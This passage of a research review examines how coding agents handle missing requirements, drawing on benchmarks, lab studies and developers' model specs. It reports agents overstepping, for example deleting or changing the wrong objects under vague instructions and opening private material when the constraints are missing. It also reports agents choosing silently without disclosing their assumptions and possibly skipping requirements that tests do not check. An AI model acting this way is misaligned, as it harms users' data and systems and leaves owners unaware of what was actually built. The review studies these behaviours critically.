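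How an agent receives requirements also matters. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks in 12 programming languages, derived from existing open-source projects. The opening request averages 276 tokens (word fragments), while the full requirements document averages 6,764. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, but the user can give only prewritten answers. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of six models, passed 38.2% of the test cases. No model passed every test case in more than 13 of the 480 tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

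On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the agents all the prepared answers at the start, along with the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full document, even though the answers restored nearly all of the missing content. These models evidently made worse use of a list of separate answers than of one coherent description, which is another reason to doubt that a chat log can replace a specification.

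Runnable examples made a bigger difference. When Peng and colleagues put files with sample inputs and expected outputs in the workspace, one model, GLM-5.1, passed 61.8% of test cases, up from 37.4%. The model could already get the same examples by asking, and with the files it uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. The files helped because the model could run them at once and fix whatever failed. In a small trial in *AgentSWE*, a coding agent built agents to translate scientific PDFs. These scored 0 out of 100 when the coding agent had no example cases and 34.3 when it had two. Two more examples brought no further gain.

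Written requirements alone do not ensure that a coding agent builds working software. The AgentSWE tasks state everything that the tests check, but the best coding agent averaged 19.1 out of 100 when it had to create a new agent. More than half of the test runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed page designs along with written requirements and found controls that did not respond in 90.1% of the web applications they audited. A broken application is therefore poor evidence that the prompt left something out. To show that missing requirements caused the failure, researchers need to compare the result with what the same agent builds from the full requirements.

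### Finishing the task and breaking the rules

Missing requirements cause different kinds of damage. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of information: the goal of a task, its context (such as which data to use) and the constraints on how the agent may carry it out. It adapts 48 short computer tasks from two existing benchmarks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, one of the three kinds of information is either ambiguous or missing.

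One task, for example, is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to submit a "suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal just names the file. In a task about sales figures, the complete version identifies the authoritative data source, while in the version with ambiguous context the agent is told to work out which of the available sources to use.

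Huang and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses and ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored completion and compliance separately, and a run had to meet both to count as a success. A run is complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps. It is compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the full version, including any it never saw.

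| Information given to the agent | Completed | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals mostly led to unfinished work. Completion rates were low partly because the experiment gave no answer to agents that stopped to ask what was wanted, and counted their runs as incomplete. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions.

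This is a good model of software that works but breaks an unstated rule. Every completed run without the constraints broke at least one of them, but someone who judges the result by trying it would see only the first column of the table. Since 77.0% of tasks were completed with the constraints and 77.5% without them, that person might conclude that the constraints made no difference.

Much of the size of the effect comes from how Huang and colleagues designed the tasks. In one, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that opening them exposes private information and is unnecessary. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings, and adds an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material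 that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet has followed its instructions, and a careful human assistant might well do the same.

The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence about the agents' judgement. If nothing in the request or the surroundings reveals a rule, even a perfect agent can obey it only by luck. The more tempting the forbidden action is, the less likely that luck becomes, and the task designers made it very tempting here. In an ordinary project, an agent's usual habits will often agree with the unstated rule. For instance, an agent can guess that most clinics do not want their patient list on the public web.

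The ambiguous version is a fairer test. In the meeting task, it still tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, although it describes the restricted tools as part of the submission process. Across all tasks, compliance fell by 52 points to 46.6% in this version, and by 94 points when the constraints were missing. The average drop of 73 points combines these two very different versions.

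The AM-Bench tasks also differ from software projects. Their constraints concern what an agent opens or does while it works, whereas the clinic's rule about who may read a patient's notes concerns what the finished program does for years afterwards. Each run is also limited to five minutes. The tasks support an argument by analogy about whole applications, but they do not measure how often such applications break unstated rules.

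Agents also miss unstated rules that they could have discovered. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios, which are not software projects. In each one, a simple request leaves a constraint unstated, for example about privacy or accessibility, and the agent can find it by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

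### Nine ways in which applications failed

Benchmarks with automatic tests count failures but often reveal little about what a user would experience. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, took a more exploratory approach. Its researchers built more than 15 applications step by step with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit), wrote down every failure they noticed and sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns:

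- **Layout:** the days of a calendar appear in a single column instead of a grid.
- **State**, meaning what the program keeps track of during use: a user drags one task below another, and the list ends up in the wrong order.
- **Business logic**, meaning the rules and calculations particular to the application: a shop works out a discount incorrectly.
- **Data management:** the program looks up a ticket with the wrong one of its two identification numbers.
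- **External services:** the agent uses a made-up access key for an AI service, so a journal app shows a stock sentence instead of a summary of the day's entry.
- **Security:** an assistant answers ordinary users' questions from private code meant for administrators.
- **Repeated code:** two functions each contain their own copy of the same setup, so someone has to make every later change twice.
- **Awareness of the existing code:** the agent writes a standard algorithm by hand although a library already provides it. Such failures became more common as projects grew.
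- **Error handling:** a request fails, but the screen says "Generating…" forever, and the error message appears only in a console for developers.

DAPLab considers error handling and business logic the most serious and common problems, because the application often seems to work. For example, the discount rule was 10% off any order over $40, but the agent took 10% off each item that cost more than $40. If the shop's owner tests the site with one $50 item, both rules give $5 off. A customer who buys a $30 item and a $25 item should get $5.50 off but gets nothing.

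In this example the user had stated the rule, and the agent misapplied it. The failures the lab found therefore include missing requirements, misunderstood requirements and plain programming errors, which the researchers did not count separately. They also did not build the same applications from detailed specifications for comparison. They finished testing in November 2025, and Claude and Cline both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The study is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often they occur.

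A follow-up by members of the same lab is smaller but more controlled. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable to build the same four applications in four stages: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation of the code and a change to a feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before the systems generated anything, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system.

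In some of these failures, rules disappeared between one stage and the next. In a scheduling app for a workshop, each speaker could have only one time slot. After a later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, all three systems stopped enforcing the one-slot limit, although the two rules do not conflict. In a task board, an early rule prevented users from moving a task straight from "not started" to "finished". After the researchers had the systems turn the board into a whiteboard, all three allowed that move.

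Other failures appeared only when the user reloaded the page. All three image galleries saved a user's favourites by their position on the page instead of by image, so a reload could change which pictures were marked as favourites. Lovable's scheduling app lost its list of speakers and its schedule. The prompt had not asked the app to keep either one after a reload, but it had referred to "my speaker list", and few users would expect their list to vanish.

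Among these experiments, the lost rules come closest to showing that poor records cause harm within one project. Each rule was still in an earlier message from the user, but the program no longer followed it. Vir and colleagues did not test whether a separate list of current rules would have prevented this.

### From benchmark tasks to whole projects

Experiments that vary the information given to agents while keeping the task and tests the same leave little doubt that hiding requirements causes agents to deliver worse software. They cannot show how often people's own prompts leave out something important. Wang et al. and Peng et al. created vague requests by removing details from finished documents, and Li et al. tested requirements that had already turned out to be critical. People who write their own prompts may leave out different things, including many for which they would accept any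 reasonable choice. A benchmark usually marks such a choice wrong unless it matches the hidden answer.

In other ways, the benchmarks are too lenient. SWE-Clar tests about five requirements per job, although the original jobs had at least eight milestones each and must have involved many more decisions. Software can therefore pass all the tests and still contain wrong guesses. Li and colleagues also replaced real accounts, business records and deployment with artificial substitutes so that the jobs could run on a local computer. That was sensible for a repeatable test, but it means a wrong guess about access can't expose real people's data, as it could in real use.

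Architecture is even harder to judge this way, because tests of behaviour deliberately accept any internal structure that gives the right output. Peng and colleagues asked a language model to rate the design of the finished code, and compared its ratings of 200 projects with those of three graduate students. The correlation was only 0.47. The students also agreed little with one another, scoring 0.22 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

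None of these benchmarks tests whether the reasons for a decision are preserved. That would require giving the finished program to another person or agent months later and asking for a change that depends on knowing why the first agent built it as it did. The four stages of the FlowCheck study come closest, but they test only whether the software still follows earlier rules.

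## Do models ask, guess or state their assumptions?

In SWE-Clar, one model's pass rate rose from 6% to 49% when it could question a simulated client. An agent gets that benefit only if it asks, and when a prompt leaves something out, it can instead guess or state an assumption.

### Four ways to handle a gap

Suppose an agent is building the clinic's booking site and reaches the page that shows why each patient is coming in. The owner never said who may read it. The agent can ask her. It can also pick an answer and tell her, for example by writing "All staff can read this. Tell me if only the treating therapist should." Or it can pick an answer without telling her, or stop work.

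When the agent asks a question, it interrupts the owner and may have to wait for her reply. If it states an assumption instead, it can keep working, but this protects her only if she reads the assumption, understands it and has the agent correct it when it is wrong. A silent choice takes none of her time until it causes trouble. If the agent stops work, it avoids a wrong guess but leaves her without a site.

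The best option depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's guess about the notes has a 0.4 probability of being wrong, and that an uncorrected mistake would waste 500 minutes of the owner's time. If the agent chooses silently, she loses 0.4 × 500 = 200 minutes on average. Answering a question takes her two minutes. Reading a stated assumption takes half a minute, and if she catches three out of four wrong ones and needs ten minutes to have each corrected, she loses 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 500) = 53.5 minutes on average. Asking is therefore best. But if the gap concerns the colour of a button, and a wrong colour wastes only one minute, a silent choice loses her 0.4 minutes on average, which is less than either alternative.

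A good agent would therefore use several of these options in one project. To do that, it has to notice each gap in the requirements, judge how much depends on it, and ask questions the user can answer.

### Asking when told to ask

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well eleven coding agents ask questions about small programming exercises. The 750 original exercises had complete instructions, and GPT-4o wrote three vaguer versions of each. One version omits the goal, another omits a technical condition such as "sort in descending order", and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three senior engineers reviewed the tasks. A scripted user answers the agents' questions, so an agent that asks about the sort order learns that it is descending.

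The agents' first replies identified between 54% and 66% of the missing conditions. The agents differed much more over a whole conversation, in which GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, and Aider, a harness running GPT-5, recovered only 40%.

The models also differed in how many turns they needed to clear up a condition. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5, because it tended to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4, because it would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer and only then ask about the sort order. ClarEval's combined score penalises such delays by giving a credit of 1/log₂(*t* + 1) for a condition cleared up in turn *t*, which is 1 for the first turn, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The exact penalty is arbitrary, since it isn't based on measurements of how much an extra message bothers people.

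GPT-4o did slightly worse with vague words than with missing information. When it wrote code directly from the unclarified exercises, it solved 6.7% of those with a vague term and about 10% of the others, compared with 89% after clarification. A missing sort order is fairly easy to notice, but "organize the list" looks like a complete instruction. Prompts for whole applications are full of such wording, such as "Members can reserve tools."

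Li and colleagues told every agent to seek clarification, so ClarEval measures how well agents ask but not whether they would ask without being told to. The exercises are also easier than real projects in one respect, because every gap has a definite answer and the scripted user always knows it.

### Which questions are worth asking

Real users know only some things, and only some of what they know would change the result. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both problems using 500 real reports of problems in open-source Python projects. GPT-5 rewrote each report three times, each time leaving out randomly chosen kinds of information, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. A coding agent solved 23.7% of the problems in a sample of 700 shortened reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

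To find out which information mattered most, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present. They measured how much each kind contributed to the predictions using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The Shapley value of the error message, for example, is the average change in the prediction from adding the error message to every possible combination of the other information. Details of the error had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by guidance on how to make the repair (0.098) and details of the software environment. The expected behaviour had a smaller effect (0.057). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only suggestive.

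The order is also specific to repairs. The owner of a new booking site has no error message to report, and most of what she can contribute is the expected behaviour.

The findings on answerable questions are easier to apply to new software. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe, such as the web address in an error message. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internals, such as which error-handling logic had failed.

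Asking more questions often brought no further improvement, and sometimes the agent did worse, apparently because the extra answers added irrelevant material. The researchers trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the problems with help from either this model or GPT-5, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. GPT-5 also played the user and could consult the full report, so the study does not show how a real person would handle either number of questions.

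### What agents do when they can simply act

An agent has to recognise that something is missing before it can ask a good question. *Ambig-SWE* (2026), an earlier benchmark with the same first author, found that models struggled to tell incomplete problem reports from complete ones, although they did much better on the incomplete ones when they asked questions.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that are given vague instructions and can act without seeking approval for each step. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting an old copy of some code or restarting a server. Each task has the same correct action in all 32 of its wordings, which vary in how clearly they convey that action, how precisely they identify the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread.

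How clearly the instruction identified its target made the biggest difference. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted did what the user intended and nothing more. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit that description, the figure was 8.6%, and 75.1% of the runs affected something the user had not meant. Yet agents acted only moderately less often with the vaguest references, in 59.5% of all runs compared with 70.9% with exact names.

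The next table shows what each combination of model and harness did across all the wordings. An agent "overstepped" if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. In the remaining runs, the agent neither acted nor asked a question.

| Model and harness | Did only what the user intended | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
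| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-V4 had the most correct runs and also the most harmful ones, because it nearly always acted. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would rank it first. Behavior also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more prominent option, but they did not test this.

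Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. The potential for damage made little difference to how often they asked. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between targets and actions to whether the agent has definite options to ask about. An agent that finds five old copies can ask which one to delete, but a vague intention gives it no such list.

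If that explanation is right, short prompts for whole applications are especially unlikely to make a model ask the questions that matter. The clinic owner's sentence doesn't mention patient notes at all, so it contains no unclear reference to them for a model to ask about. However, this extrapolates from operations tasks to new software, and Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models that stronger ones have since overtaken.

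Some evidence about stated assumptions comes from outside programming. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on incomplete questions without warning them that anything might be missing. On the least complete questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In eight of the nine combinations of agent and question set, most runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed the gap.

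The resulting reports met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A reader checking the sources would have found little wrong, even if the report answered a different question. Trying out an application has the same weakness, because the application can run without errors and still follow the wrong rule.

For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it showed no awareness of the gap. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions. As Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may state them mainly when a question is hard to interpret, and any guess is then likely to be wrong. The experiment also had no user to correct the assumption, which is the main reason for stating one.

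### Why agents may learn to choose silently

Models may guess silently because training rewards it. Developers can train a coding model on tasks where automatic tests decide the reward. If nobody is available to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward, so even a guess with a one in ten chance of being right is better than a question. AM-Bench scored its agents in a similar way, counting runs that ended with a question as incomplete.

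Agents could also learn from tests to skip whatever the tests do not cover. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *TESTJACK* that an agent may recognise a requirement that the prompt implies but does not state, and still leave it out, because rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour and harnesses often instruct agents to make minimal changes. They did not test either cause.

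Their main results fit the explanation. They audited 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, by writing more tests for requirements the official ones might have missed. Of these solutions, 34.4% broke at least one requirement. In one task, a music server had to record which image files belong to each album. The agent's code collected the file names, which the official test checked, but did not create the database column to store them.

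But careless mistakes would produce the same pattern. Yao and colleagues audited only solutions that had passed the official tests, so any fault they found had to be in behaviour those tests did not check. The music server's requirement was also explicit in the prompt, so the example provides little evidence about unstated ones.

It is also often debatable whether an agent should have inferred an unstated requirement. Yao and colleagues blamed the prompt rather than the solutions if more than half of the models skipped such a requirement. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in one benchmark had underspecified prompts. One task concerned a program that watches a website and declares it recovered after a set number of successful checks. The prompt was compatible with then reporting either the number of successes that had led to the recovery or zero. All seven solutions reported the two successes,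 while the official solution reset the count first and reported zero.

Models might all skip a requirement because nothing rewards it, because they misread the prompt in the same way, or because no reader could have known about it. Researchers could separate these causes by training copies of one model with and without rewards for untested requirements. The evidence that the harness matters is slightly stronger, because Codex-5.1-mini's rate of asking depended heavily on it. But the two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode, differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show whether instructions to make minimal changes caused the difference.

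### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A model building a whole application from a short prompt faces mostly such situations.

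Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two other relevant passages. In one, honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and is uncertain about. The other, a new subsection, covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. If an agent is unsure who may read patients' notes and chooses "all staff" without mentioning it, that behaviour would be hard to reconcile with the passage on honesty.

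The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contained a more concrete rule. It used the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists the rules of an earlier version by rank. In that version, stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline, a default that other instructions can override. Mowshowitz later compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

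Under the version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

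Measured behaviour falls short of these aims. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". UnderSpecBench provides a rough check on the desktop rule. Codex-5.1-mini, running in Codex, acted in 47.4% of runs where a mistake would have stayed contained and in 48.8% where it could have spread through a shared system. A model that weighed the consequences of a wrong assumption should have held back more often in the second case. Codex-5.1-mini is older than the October 2026 Spec, so this result cannot show whether the new wording has helped.

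The aim of being truthful about uncertainty also applies when an agent reports on finished work. If the clinic's price list is missing and the agent fills in typical prices without saying so, the owner sees a finished site and has little reason to check the prices.

### The case for asking more, and the case against

Some coding products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, have planning modes in which the agent studies the project, can ask questions and drafts a plan before it changes any files. The user can then correct the agent's wrong guesses before any code depends on them.

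The strongest argument for asking more questions is how much the answers help, as the gain in SWE-Clar shows. A question can also raise something the user hasn't considered. The clinic's owner may have no opinion on late cancellations until the agent asks what to charge for them. If it didn't ask, she would learn what it had chosen only when a patient complained.

However, people stop paying attention if software interrupts them too often. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and the company introduced a more automatic mode in response to this fatigue. These requests concern whether the agent may run a command, not what the program should do, but an owner who has approved many of them may well answer a question about requirements without reading it.

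Novices also have trouble because many of an agent's questions are about technology. The owner can't usefully say whether the database should enforce access rules for each row, so the agent could instead ask whether the receptionist should be able to read why a patient is coming in, which she can easily answer, and work out the database rule from that. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' finding about observable behaviour suggests that agents should translate their questions in this way. When a question can't be translated, such as which method to use for storing passwords, the agent should choose a sound default instead of asking.

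A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask a few questions about choices where a mistake would be harmful and hard to notice, and to list its other assumptions in plain language. The list would still miss some assumptions. In AssumptionMiner, models were worst at finding those about storage and security, which are among the ones an owner most needs to see. None of these studies tested this compromise on people without technical training who were building a complete application, so it is unknown how many questions they would answer well or how much of the list they would read.

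Even a good answer may be lost if nobody writes it down outside the chat. A later session that has only the code has no record of which choices the owner made and which the agent guessed.

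## Demonstrations and repository studies of unexamined architecture

An agent that builds the clinic's booking site also chooses the database, the login system and how to divide the site into parts, often without asking. Behavioural tests pass with any structure that works, so the evidence about these choices comes from reading the code that agents write and from following projects over time.

### How an agent settles the structure

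*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) surveys six coding tools and identifies five mechanisms by which agents make architectural decisions: the choice of model, the division of the task, defaults, templates and integration protocols.

The choice of model can affect a program's structure, though people who pick one from a menu probably don't think of it that way. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by Amplifying, a company that sells measurements of model choices to software vendors, compares how five Claude models handled the same requests in the same new projects. One request was to add caching, which means keeping copies of recent results so that pages load faster. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache. In a Python project, for example, it proposed Redis, a separate program that can store these copies. Fable 5 wrote its own, a small store in the program's memory,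 in 16 of 28 cases. That works well while the clinic runs one copy of its site. If the clinic later needs two copies to handle more visitors, each will have its own cache, and one may show a slot as free after the other has booked it.

Agents also divide up the work. Claude Code can give individual files to sub-agents, and Cursor can run several agents side by side. If one agent builds the clinic's calendar and another builds its payments, the program will probably be split the same way, and each part may contain its own code for checking whether a slot is free. Konrad and colleagues describe this mechanism but did not measure it.

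When nobody has set a rule, an agent falls back on habits from its training. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, an earlier Amplifying study, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. The login system chosen by the three models they tested depended largely on the project's framework. In a project that used Next.js, a framework for building websites, the models chose NextAuth, a ready-made login library, in 91% of the answers with a clear choice. In a Python project, they wrote the login code themselves every time.

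An agent's reason for a choice may have little to do with the application. In one of Amplifying's later tests, Fable 5 built a login that runs entirely in the visitor's browser instead of using Supabase, a service that supplies a database and logins. It explained that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". A browser-only login is good enough for a demonstration, but it could not protect patients' records, since visitors control their own browsers.

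A template can settle several choices before the user types anything. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of web application building, gives every agent instructions that specify React for the pages and Supabase for the database, logins and file storage, whatever the application is. In one set of instructions for VISTA, Guo and colleagues instead let the agent choose technologies to suit the task. They told it to document its choice in the project's README file but did not ask for its reasons.

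The last mechanism is how a tool connects the application to outside services. Many newer tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to find and call one another's functions. Older tools write the connection directly into the code, which ties the application to the platform that generated it. If the clinic's site sends appointments to the owner's calendar, this choice affects how hard the site is to move elsewhere.

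Konrad and colleagues say that agents make these decisions all at once, in seconds, and leave no record of why, but the claim about records is no longer quite true. Fable 5 left a note with each of the 16 caches it wrote by hand, naming Redis as the later replacement, and one note explained that memory was the right place for the cache in a program that runs as a single process. Across all kinds of task, Fable named a possible replacement product for 53 of the 163 components it wrote itself, but some of these notes were only in its closing message.

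### One chatbot, three prompts

Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, each time from a different prompt and without shared context, to illustrate how a prompt can shape a program.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main parts, besides the web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | A loader for the list, a chat handler |
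| Return structured data (intent, confidence and so on) and check its format | 472 | 4 | A format checker, retries, a fallback reply |
| Use three tools: search a knowledge base, look up an account, pass the customer to a person | 827 | 6 | A registry of tools, a loop that calls them, a database |

Konrad and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt alone produced different structures for the same task. But the prompts asked for different products. A chatbot that can look up a customer's account needs more code than one that answers from a fixed list, even when human programmers write it. Each prompt was also run only once, so we can't tell how much two runs of the same prompt would have differed. They call the demonstration an illustration, "not experimental proof", and recommend repeating it with prompts that prescribe less.

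The parts nobody requested are better evidence. The second prompt asked for a format check but did not specify what should happen when a reply fails it. The agent chose to retry after increasingly long pauses and then send a stock reply. The third prompt named three tools, and the agent added an SQLite database and a limit of ten rounds of tool calls. These choices may all be sensible, but they affect what a customer sees when something goes wrong, and a user who reads only the chat might never learn of them.

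Konrad and colleagues use the term prompt-architecture coupling for the general pattern in which a phrase in the prompt makes a piece of infrastructure necessary. They list six couplings, all for applications that themselves contain a language model, and distinguish those that may fade from those that will last. A prompt that demands structured data currently requires a checker, retries and a fallback, but the need for these may shrink as models become able to guarantee the format. Giving a model tools will always require code that runs the tools and returns their results. Konrad and colleagues drew the list from the documentation of popular libraries and model providers, and nobody has tested it on a sample of real applications.

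A proper test of wording would hold the request constant and vary only its phrasing. Ong and Vikati came closer to this, with five phrasings of each request and three runs per model. They found that the agent's choice was 76% stable across phrasings on average, and that the existing project mattered more than the phrasing. For ordinary components, then, careful rewording seems to be a weaker way to control the architecture than naming the component one wants.

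### The same few technologies

By default, agents build many different applications from the same parts. Konrad and colleagues report that the application builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all default to the programming language TypeScript, the styling toolkit Tailwind, and React. In Ong and Vikati's tests, the three models agreed on the most common choice in 18 of 20 categories when compared within one kind of project. Some agreement is to be expected, because all three models came from Anthropic and were probably trained on much the same material. The agreement is also far from complete, as Fable 5 chose Stripe for every payment system but the database PostgreSQL in only 53% of its database answers.

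One likely cause is that agents do better with familiar technology. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), agents built the same applications with different frameworks. They mostly succeeded with established frameworks and repeatedly failed with newer or niche ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models also prefer established libraries. It notes that this often makes the code more reliable, but warns of a feedback loop in which models learn from code that other models wrote and popular tools become even more popular.

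A conventional choice is probably a good one for the clinic, because many programmers and agents can maintain a React site and a booking system isn't technically unusual. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) examined 48 implementations of five applications that three agentic code editors built from scratch. The editors handled logins and simple record-keeping well, but made many more errors on a system that spreads jobs over several background workers. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, so current models should manage more. Conventional choices are riskier when an application needs something they don't provide, and a user who never saw the choice will find that hard to notice.

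Once a choice is in the code, later sessions tend to copy it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to extend a small task-management program. They tested six details that could be decided either way, such as whether a task's identifier is a number or text. With no examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each detail. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

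That figure needs a caveat because the agents were told to follow the project's conventions, and maintainers usually want consistency. But as with the clinic's 15-minute hold, the code does not show whether anyone had a reason for the pattern. If the first session on the clinic's site puts access checks in the page rather than on the server, the next session has an example to imitate. Zhu and colleagues studied only small details, though. They also found that a written rule that took priority over the existing code reliably changed the agents' behaviour.

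### Structure decided late

*Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small, experienced team used conversational code generation to build two systems meant for real use. One is a platform where project teams upload documents and teach an AI assistant by chatting with it. The other answers students' and researchers' questions from collections of documents and cites its sources. The tools quickly produced working pages, database models and routine functions, but the team had to redo much of the structure beneath them.

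On the first platform, several organisations share one database, so every request for data must include a filter such as "only documents from this project". Early versions of the generated code left the filter out, which risked showing one project's documents to another. Adding the filter later is harder. If the clinic's owner lets a second clinic use her site, and the program reads the database in 40 places, someone has to add a filter to all 40. If they miss one, the site can still work in a demonstration while exposing one clinic's data to the other.

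Timing also caused problems. The system converts each uploaded document into numerical form so that it can search the text by meaning. The first versions did this while the user waited, which caused long delays for large uploads and made the early prototypes unstable under repeated use. The team moved the slow work to background workers, separate processes that take jobs from a queue, and added caching and monitoring. Moving work to the background also means the program must keep track of unfinished jobs and decide what to do when one fails. Shuvo and colleagues conclude that infrastructure decisions "cannot be deferred".

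Some decisions were not technical. The tools could write code to save a memory, but they could not infer when something said in a chat should become permanent knowledge. The team decided that the assistant should learn from uploaded files, selected messages that mention the assistant, and administrators' feedback. If new information conflicted with its memory, an administrator would review the conflict before the memory changed. The tools could also produce citations but had no standard for a correct one. Early versions cited sources without checking that the answer matched the passage, so the developers had to define what counts as a match and add a check.

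The team had written down its requirements, including project separation and background processing, before it began, yet Shuvo and colleagues say that generated code often ignored such constraints. They also say that the constraints were usually missing from the code unless the prompt stated them. The report doesn't distinguish cases where the model never received a requirement from cases where it disregarded one it was given. It is a retrospective account of two projects by the people who built them, with no comparison team that worked by hand. It is good evidence about which decisions can go wrong and what correcting them involves, but not about how often this happens.

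### What happens to projects that adopt agents

Larger studies follow hundreds of projects on GitHub and use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopt an agent with the change in similar projects that don't. The second group is needed because projects change even without an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects grow by 15% in the six months after adopting an agent, while similar projects without one grow by 2% over the same months. The estimated effect of the agent is the difference, 13 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate if neither had adopted an agent. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups were growing at similar rates before the adoption.

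Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, applied this method to 151 open-source Java projects. Of these, 74 showed signs of agent use, such as an instruction file or a commit that named an agent as co-author, and 77 were similar projects without them. They analysed 1,811 monthly snapshots, covering up to six months before and after each adoption. The two groups had developed in parallel beforehand.

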